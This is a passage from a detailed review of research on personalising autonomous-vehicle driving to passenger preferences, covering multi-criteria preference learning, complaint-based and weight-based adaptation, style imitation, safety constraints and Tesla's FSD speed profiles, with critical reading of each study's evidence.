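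The researchers chose two target sets before collecting the data. The first required at least 40 percent on collision risk, 20 percent on quickness and 30 percent on the other attributes. The second required at least 25 percent on every attribute and a combined total of at least 90 percent on aggression and collision risk. The first set produced a mixture called R1, which used all five policies. The second set produced R2, which used E 65 percent of the time and C 31 percent.

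In phase two, 41 people compared these mixtures with the original policies. R2 beat C, which had won every comparison in phase one, with 66 percent of the votes (p = 0.0298). R2 also beat A, B and D, and practically tied with E at 51 percent, so no original policy did better than R2 in this group. R1 lost to C, which got 71 percent of the votes.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method. Twenty-seven people preferred R2 to C and 14 preferred C, which is compatible with true support for R2 from about 50 to 80 percent. The test was one-sided, and it made no correction for having two chances, even though the hypothesis would have counted as confirmed if either mixture had beaten C. The simplest correction doubles the p-value to 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

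The two mixtures show how much the result depends on the target set. By the phase-one percentages, E alone fully met the first target set, as did R1 and many other mixtures, so the method had no basis for choosing R1 over E or the others. In phase two, 61 percent of people preferred E to R1. R1's loss may therefore be better explained by a target that was too easy than by a flaw in Blackwell winners in general.

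The second target set was much more restrictive. E alone fell short because its results against C on aggression and collision risk added up to only 86 percent. C alone fell short because only 11 percent of people found it quicker than B. A mixture of just C and E met the target only if C's share was between 29 and 33 percent. If the researchers had set the minimum for quickness at 20 percent instead of 25, any C share from 29 to 57 percent would have met the target.

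C's win under all nine weightings is also less impressive than it sounds. Three of the five attributes reward caution: less aggression, more conservative driving and a lower risk of collision. People's answers on the first two differed by less than 5 points on average, so the two questions may have measured nearly the same thing. Quickness never has a weight above 0.30 in the seven weightings that Bhatia and colleagues print. B would have beaten C if quickness had a weight above about a third and the other four attributes shared the rest equally.

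The researchers also decided which direction of each attribute counted as good, so a passenger who found C too timid would still have given it a point for being conservative.

D's reward attracted it to obstacles, so it is puzzling that people judged it safer than C 45 percent of the time and more conservative than C 52 percent of the time. Either this attraction hardly affected D's driving in the clips, or people couldn't judge these attributes from an overhead view. The study doesn't report asking anyone the same question twice, so it can't show whether people answered more reliably about attributes than about whole policies.

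### Mixtures that drive differently from their parts

The mixtures in the study drew a policy at random every 18 time steps rather than once per trip. The longer clips lasted 80 steps, so about 88 percent of R2's runs of that length would use more than one policy. People were therefore judging drives that changed style along the way, not a random selection of the drives they had seen in phase one.

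This matters because the method predicts a mixture's results by averaging those of its parts. The table compares these predictions, calculated from phase one, with the votes R2 received against C in phase two.

| R2 against C | Predicted | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less aggressive | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 45% | 59% |
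| Overall preference | 42% | 66% |

The averages were far too low for the overall preference, as Bhatia and colleagues expected. But they were also too low for four of the five attributes, where the method assumes that averaging works. Small samples and differences between the two groups of people may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

For R1, averaging erred in the other direction. It predicted that 44 percent would find R1 more conservative than C, but only 20 percent did. R1 was within its target set according to the predicted averages, but missed it by 10 points in people's actual answers. R1 may have looked erratic because it often switched between five different styles, while R2 mostly alternated between two compatible ones.

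So R2's success doesn't clearly support the explanation that people value a balance between attributes. R2 might simply be a good sixth policy that the researchers found by combining two others. An engineer could test this by having people compare R2 with a version that picks C or E once per trip. Whatever the explanation, she should collect new answers about a mixture before using it in a car.

### Where the target comes from

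In the 2020 NeurIPS version of *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the designer chooses the target set and that a bad choice could lead to unexpected behaviour. They leave open whether software could make the choice. In the published reviews, the NeurIPS reviewers raise the same problem. One observes that the choice determined whether the method beat the von Neumann winner in the study, and another asks whether people could supply the target set themselves.

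Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, avoid the choice by treating every attribute alike. They train language models with a checklist for each request, and another language model judges pairs of answers on each item. Their algorithm, PROSPER, finds the item on which the model being trained currently does worst and adjusts it to do better there. This removes the need for separate minimums, but training can then focus on a trivial item as readily as on an important one.

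PROSPER also limits the model's opponents by penalising those that differ greatly from the model's starting version. If the opponent could be any policy, every model might look bad on some item, and the algorithm couldn't separate better models from worse ones.

Their experiments also test separate judgements directly, though with a language model as the judge. On 100 requests, the judge's preferences formed fewer cycles when it considered one checklist item at a time than when it gave a single verdict on the whole list. Some cycles remained, so splitting a question doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking, even within one attribute.

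The effect on the trained models was mixed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general conversation, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 49.2 when trained with separate judgements and 44.2 with a single verdict on the list. A method that combined separate scores using weights supplied by a language model scored 42.5. On AlpacaEval, separate judgements and the single verdict scored nearly the same, at 55.4 and 55.3.

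Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, let the designer adjust how much balance the target requires. Their target sets contain all results that satisfy

(Σ αᵢ · zᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≥ c

Here zᵢ is the average reward on attribute i, αᵢ is its weight, c is the required level, and p is at most 1. At p = 1 the left side is a weighted sum. Lower values of p penalise a poor result on any attribute more heavily, and as p approaches −∞ only the worst attribute counts.

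With equal weights, drives X and Y tie at 0.60 when p is 1. When p is −1, X scores 0.45 and Y scores 0.53, because X's smoothness is only 0.3. An even mixture of X and Y averages 0.65 on speed and 0.55 on smoothness, so it scores 0.60 when p is −1.

Xiong and Singh propose learning the weights and p from data and setting c by human choice or trial and error. They estimate an attribute's weight from how often people report it, although this frequency also depends on how often the options differ on that attribute. With several groups of users, the algorithm can either look for results that lie in every group's target set or minimise a combined measure of how far the results are from each set.

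*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) takes a similar approach but doesn't learn from comparisons. It describes a policy that aims for a set of acceptable average totals and updates the set as it acts, so that later actions can still bring the average into the set.

Average scores can differ from what a passenger experiences on a given trip. A car that picks X or Y at random with equal probability has the same average scores as a car that always takes the halfway drive M, but each of its trips is either rough or slow. A target set defined by averages accepts both cars or neither. If a passenger needs a smoothness of at least 0.5 on every trip, the designer has to apply that minimum to each drive.

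A minimum also leaves open which acceptable option to choose. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) settles this for language models by maximising one main objective while keeping the others above their thresholds. In one test, the main objective was helpfulness and the threshold applied to harmlessness. A car could similarly choose the fastest drive with a smoothness of at least 0.5, which among X, Y and M is M. With a threshold of 0.6 it would choose Y, so the ride depends heavily on a threshold that somebody has to set.

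Researchers can also infer such numbers from choices. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) proposes estimating both the weights and the levels a person aspires to from her preferences among complete options. She doesn't have to state any numbers, but the quality of the estimates depends on how consistent her answers are. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses the simpler linear model and estimates only the weights, from pairwise comparisons. One version of its algorithm is guaranteed to converge on the person's true weights.

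Both approaches ask people about complete options again. For a car, that would mean working out the minimum smoothness a passenger will accept from her choices between drives such as X and Y. Separate questions were meant to spare her from comparing conflicting pairs like these.

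## Cars that adjust to their passengers

A passenger won't compare dozens of paired videos before a drive to work, and she may want a different drive on the way home. A car that adapts in use has to learn from more limited evidence, such as a complaint, a dial setting, a facial expression or a record of her own driving. These sources provide quite different information about the weight she gives each attribute of a drive.

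### Complaints about one attribute

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *User-Driven Adaptation*, let the passenger object. Their software scores each route with a weighted sum of efficiency, road condition and aesthetic appeal, which covers both greenery and quiet. It starts with equal weights. After a complaint, it looks for new weights with a high value of

f = λ₁ · f₁ + λ₂ · f₂ + λ₃ · f₃

where the λs set how much each term counts. The first term keeps the new weights close to the old ones, on the assumption that tastes change gradually. The second is a large penalty if the best route under the new weights passes through a place she complained about.

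The third term depends on what she said. "Too bumpy" implies that road condition should count for more, so the software applies a penalty that shrinks as that weight rises and reaches zero once it has risen by a set margin, between 0.1 and 0.2. With a margin of 0.15, the closest weights that avoid the penalty are about 0.48 on road condition and 0.26 on each of the others. "Road condition takes precedence over efficiency" implies an order, so the software penalises weights that reverse it. "I don't like this road" implies nothing about the weights, so only the first two terms apply.

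As printed, f₁ has the wrong sign and would favor weights farther from the old ones. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.

A passenger's complaint can be evidence of how much she values smoothness. If the car chose a drive using its current weights and she finds the ride too rough, those weights may be too low on smoothness. Asking her which of two drives is smoother doesn't provide this evidence, because she could give the same answer whatever her weights.

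The weakness of this method is that a passenger who complains about one attribute doesn't say what she would give up to improve it. Suppose the car has correctly learned weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on smoothness, and she correctly calls drive X rough but still prefers it to drive Y. With a margin of 0.15, the car raises the weight on smoothness to 0.55, and Y now scores 0.62 to X's 0.57. If she then complains that Y is slow, the car raises the weight on speed from 0.45 to 0.60 and goes back to X.

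In the user study, 20 people from a university campus watched videos of simulated drives on three maps, each with four routes. For each map, they first saw the recommended route and could complain that it was too noisy, too bumpy or too long, or say only that they disliked it. They then rated all four routes.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints about the recommended route | 20 | 11 | 2 |
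| People who ranked it first | 4 | 12 | 19 |

This is a large improvement, but every participant used the adapting version. Without a group whose weights stayed equal, we can't tell how much of the change came from the complaints and how much from the maps. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the drives lasted only 40 to 80 seconds, so a longer route hardly inconvenienced participants. Participants watched the drives on a screen, so they couldn't feel the bumps.

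By the end, the learned weights had a median similarity of 0.990 to the weights participants reported for themselves, where 1 means identical proportions. The equal weights everyone started with already scored 0.926. Similarity on this measure can be high even when the weights differ noticeably. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have a similarity of 0.94 to equal weights.

The self-reports were not very stable either. Only 7 of the 20 participants reported the same weights before and after the experiment. One objected to long routes at first, then changed their mind after watching the noisy, bumpy short ones. This supports collecting complaints during the journey instead of asking for weights in advance.

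### Weights the passenger sets

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, let the passenger choose how much weight each objective gets. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the software receives a separate reward for each objective instead of a single total. Their software draws new weights at random for each training drive and gives them to the policy as an input, so the trained policy can respond to any weights without further training.

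The passenger's weights cover four attributes. Comfort penalises abrupt changes in speed, steering and acceleration. Aggressiveness rewards hard acceleration and sharp turns, so it conflicts almost directly with comfort. Efficiency rewards gentle use of the throttle. Speed rewards staying close to a target tied to the speed limit, so a passenger who puts all her weight on speed isn't asking the car to exceed the limit.

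A fifth reward, for core driving, never changes. It encourages progress along the route and braking for hazards, and penalises collisions, speeding and leaving the road or lane.

In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the car's sideways acceleration at one junction peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared with all the weight on aggressiveness, compared with 0.9 with all of it on comfort. Across 480 test drives, more weight on speed made the car faster and more weight on comfort made it slower and smoother. More weight on efficiency reduced acceleration but left the average speed about the same.

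The driving itself was poor. Even the best version completed only 57 percent of each route on average. Its driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, was 42 percent. The car also ignored traffic lights.

The study shows that changing the weights changes the driving, but no people took part, so it doesn't show that passengers can find the weights they want. Few people could say in advance what a comfort weight of 0.6 feels like. They could adjust the weight until the ride felt right, much as users in the work by Guan and colleagues asked for more or less of an attribute, but here each adjustment also changes how much the other three attributes count.

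### Weights learned from whole trips

In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a car that learns the weights without asking the passenger anything. Sensors in the cabin would measure her emotional state throughout each trip, and the software would assume that she prefers whichever of two trips has the higher average score. This would let it compare whole trips without requiring her to remember them. It would then use the Bradley–Terry model to update the weights on speed, gentle acceleration and motion sickness, while the weight on collision risk stays fixed.

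So far the passengers are only simulated. Alice cares only about speed. Bob weighs speed against acceleration and sickness. Zoey likes speed, but her score drops sharply as soon as her sickness reaches 1 on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). Each passenger has three versions that differ in how easily they get sick, making nine scenarios.

The average emotion score had improved in seven of the nine scenarios after 256 one-minute drives in each. For two versions of Alice, the average improved only because one of the four test drives got better by enough to outweigh the other three. A real passenger would need more than four hours of driving to supply this much data.

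The Zoey who gets sick most easily had the worst result. Her average fell from 0.75 to −33.25 because she crossed her threshold in one of four test drives. A weighted sum can penalize sickness more heavily, but it can't represent that 0.9 is fine and 1.1 is intolerable. Zoey needs a minimum standard, like those in the 2020 study by Bhatia and colleagues.

Bob's results show that comparing whole rides can leave the weight of each attribute unclear. The same formula generates his emotion score in all three versions, yet the learned weight on sickness was 0.81 for the version least prone to it and 0.03 for the version most prone. The weights needn't match the formula, because the car measures sickness on a curved scale. But Mo and colleagues also point out that acceleration causes sickness, so several combinations of weights can explain the same choices. They suggest that richer feedback may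 help. One way to get it would be to ask Bob whether the jolting or the nausea bothered him more.

In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) also ask the passenger to compare whole drives, but they don't assume that her reward is a weighted sum. Their method, preferential Bayesian optimisation, directly estimates how much she would like each setting of the car's planner and how uncertain that estimate is. The car then drives with each of two promising settings, and the method updates its estimates after she chooses between them.

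This flexibility requires many answers. In the driving task, adjusting more than three settings took an impractical number of drives, but the goal was to adjust five: the penalties on speeding up, braking, cornering and two kinds of jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). Some of the experiments would also be unpleasant for the passenger.

They therefore gave the algorithm 243 comparisons before the experiment began. Skilled drivers recorded 22 laps of a 2.4-kilometre test track in five styles, some comfortable and some quick. Four of the styles were used to build a "virtual decision-maker", which made the comparisons by preferring settings that resembled the recorded driving. The fifth was used to stand in for the passenger.

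In one run, the standard method needed about 60 comparisons (120 laps, or 288 kilometres) to reach the quality that the informed version had after one. The informed version also tried fewer extreme styles.

The virtual decision-maker judges a setting by how people drive, which may differ from how they like to be driven. Theiner and colleagues partly allow for this difference by assuming its answers are much noisier than the passenger's. But in the simulation, both sets of answers came from the same small set of drivers on the same track, so it could hardly test what happens when the two disagree strongly.

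### Learning a whole style

An alternative is to learn a person's driving style as a whole instead of learning weights. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people complete 20 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and fill in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits. One neural network turns the questionnaire into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for the recorded driving. Training moves the two embeddings from the same person closer together and embeddings from different people further apart.

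The driving policy receives a list of numbers from the questionnaire as an input, and training rewards it for driving as the person who filled in the questionnaire would. A new user only has to fill in the questionnaire, because the network that processes it stays fixed. She can also temporarily change the driving style with instructions such as "I'm tired". But the numbers have no stated meaning, so if the car corners too sharply, she can't tell which one to change.

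Wang and colleagues compared this with a policy that uses weights, based on Surmann and colleagues' approach. They tested four drivers on 12 routes each. A classifier checked whether each simulated drive matched the driver's style group, and ten evaluators rated its similarity to the driver's own recordings from 1 to 10. The table pools the published results.

| | Two drivers seen in training | Two new drivers |
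| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive My Way: drives in the right group | 22 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Weights: drives in the right group | 12 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Drive My Way: average rating | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Weights: average rating | 5.7 | 3.7 |

The gap is wide, especially for new drivers. However, the weights covered only speed and comfort, and software calculated them from measurements of each person's driving, without asking the drivers which attributes mattered to them. The two policies also differ in design, so the embedding may not account for the whole gap. Four drivers are too few to say how well either approach works in general.

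The greater problem is that both measures give a car a better score the more closely it imitates someone's driving, but the students in the driving-style study by Basu and colleagues preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. A perfect imitation could therefore be the wrong car, though people who believed that it drove like them might still like it.

A later survey supports this finding. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) describes a study of 352 people. The study concluded that cars should generally act like less aggressive human drivers, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *what driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars*. Participants answered questions about speed, lane changes and following distance without riding in a car or simulator, so this is weaker evidence than the simulator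 study, though it comes from many more people.

Carmakers are interested in learning whole styles too. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include researchers from the Chinese manufacturer Li Auto. They collect drives in one style, such as aggressive, and reward a planner for staying close to the recorded path, both on average and at the end. The training also discourages the planner from losing its general driving skills. The reward doesn't separate attributes, so if the aggressive drivers in the data also follow lorries closely, the planner learns to do the same.

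### Keeping safety out of the trade-off

Most of these designs limit what a passenger can trade for speed, partly because other people are also at risk and partly because she has little basis for judging rare dangers. If one style of driving causes a crash every 10,000 trips and another every 100,000, twenty comparisons will almost certainly contain no crash, and the riskier style may simply seem quicker.

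Passengers may also prefer driving that breaks the law. In *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues give the example of a rolling stop, where a driver slows at a stop sign without stopping. An algorithm that accurately learns the preferences of someone who likes rolling stops will produce a car that makes them.

The simplest protection is a fixed weight on safety, but it protects less than it appears to. Leaving aside the limits on the car's movements, the planner built by Mo and colleagues minimises

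0.5 · (w_speed · C_speed + w_sickness · C_sickness + w_acceleration · C_acceleration) + 0.5 · C_risk

where each C is a cost and the three w's sum to one. At the start, w_speed is 1/3, so the planner will accept up to 0.33 units of collision-risk cost to save one unit of speed cost. For one version of Alice, w_speed rises to 0.983, and the planner will then accept up to 0.98 units. Her preference for speed has tripled the risk the car takes for the same gain, although the weight on risk never changed.

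Mo and colleagues therefore add a safety supervisor that works separately from the weights. It checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan. If it predicts a collision or a departure from the road, it searches a set of simple commands for the safe one that changes the car's speed and direction least. If none is safe, it picks the command that delays the collision or departure longest.

The supervisor intervened in 1.6 percent of control steps during learning, or about one quarter-second step in every 15 seconds of driving. There were no collisions in 3,492 simulated drives. But the supervisor found no safe command in 49 steps, and both its interventions and the backup used when planning failed sometimes exceeded the car's limits. The largest sideways acceleration was 11.7 metres per second squared, against a limit of 2.2. That would alarm a passenger and might make a real car skid.

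Constraints offer firmer protection because the planner rejects any trajectory that violates them, even if it would be better in other ways. Theiner and colleagues treat road edges and tyre grip as constraints, so the passenger's choices affect only how the car drives within those limits.

Karagulle and colleagues build the protection into the score itself. Each traffic rule gives a drive a positive number if it obeys the rule and a negative number if it doesn't. The passenger's answers determine positive weights on these numbers, and for rules that must all hold, the total is the smallest weighted number instead of the sum. Here is an invented example with weights of 0.2 on stopping and 0.8 on clearing the junction in time:

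| | Stopping | Clearing the junction | Weighted sum | Smallest weighted number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full stop | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Rolling stop | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | −0.02 |

The weighted sum favours the rolling stop. If the score is the smallest weighted number instead, the rolling stop scores below zero for any positive weights, so it can never beat a drive that obeys both rules. If a passenger says she prefers it anyway, the algorithm can't fit that answer, so it fits as many of the others as it can.

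The researchers tested this with four people, who compared drives in simulated scenes with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. All the drives obeyed the rules. The method captured preferences about as well as standard methods, which usually made unsafe choices. The guarantee covers only written rules, and many dangerous manoeuvres are legal.

*Drive My Way* instead lets instructions change how much safety counts. A language model proposes the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort, along with the shortest acceptable time to a collision, and experts review them. An aggressive instruction permits smaller safety margins. With that instruction, the car succeeded on 67 percent of test routes, compared with 71 percent for a version with fixed weights. One driver's emergency braking score fell from 95 to 84 with the instruction. These losses are modest and occurred in a simulator, but they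 affect safety, the attribute that passengers are least able to judge.

Firm safety limits probably take little away from passengers who want a car that drives defensively. Those who would otherwise ask for the riskiest driving would notice the limits most.

### What Tesla drivers can choose

Cars on sale offer much simpler choices. Wang and colleagues say drivers usually get a few preset modes, such as "sport", "comfort" and "eco", or settings they adjust by hand. Tesla switched from one kind to the other in October 2025, with version 14 of the driver-assistance system it calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

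Previously, a driver could choose exactly how far above the speed limit the car would go. The release notes quoted in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) explain that the scroll wheel now selects a speed profile instead. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, lists five:

- Sloth drives under the speed limit.
- Chill keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane.
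- Standard drives at normal speed and follows the flow of traffic.
- Hurry is faster and changes lane more often.
- Mad Max is faster still, with more frequent lane changes.

The selection differs between markets. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven named only the first four.

The old setting controlled one attribute, but each new profile sets a whole driving style. Faster profiles also change lanes more often, so a driver who wants to go fast but stay in her lane has no suitable profile. Setting the two attributes separately, at five levels each, would give her 25 combinations instead of five.

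Electrek (2026) published a driver's complaint about this loss of control. The writer could once choose a number, such as 10 km/h over the limit, and now has to pick the closest profile. This is one person's opinion, but it describes a real drawback of presets. Their advantage is that a driver can choose one with a flick of the wheel, without thinking about trade-off rates on the motorway. The Driven's reviewer counted the profiles among the main improvements and completed over half of the test journeys without touching a control.

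Tesla's system also leaves more of the safety judgement to the driver than the research systems do. According to the release notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, the car sets its speed from the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. That speed may differ from the limit, and the driver remains responsible for it at all times. The car keeps the selected profile for the next journey, but the driver chooses it herself.

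### Tests with people

None of the research systems has carried a real passenger in these experiments.

| | What the person provides | People in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Complaints about a route | 20 watched videos |
| Surmann and colleagues | Weights on four attributes | None |
| Mo and colleagues | Emotional reactions to whole trips | None |
| Theiner and colleagues | Choices between whole drives | None, though the simulated passenger used real driving data |
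| Karagulle and colleagues | Choices between whole drives | 4 compared simulated drives |
| Wang and colleagues | Their own driving, a questionnaire and instructions | 30 drove a simulator and 10 rated similarity |

A video or a desktop simulator can show that one car goes faster than another, but not how hard braking feels or whether a winding road makes someone sick. Passengers' preferences differ most directly from engineers' guesses on these attributes, because only the passenger feels them.

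None of the six studies compared attribute questions with whole comparisons either. The 2018 study of the deciding-attribute question still comes closest for driving.

Zhang and colleagues may already have the data for a first attempt, because their participants complained about single attributes and also rated all four routes on every map. An analyst could estimate one set of weights from the complaints about the first map and another from the ratings of its routes, then check which set better predicts the ratings on the second map. The ratings would have an advantage, since four ratings can rank six pairs of routes while a complaint concerns only one pair. But a passenger can complain during a single ride, and she would have to travel the other three routes to rate them.
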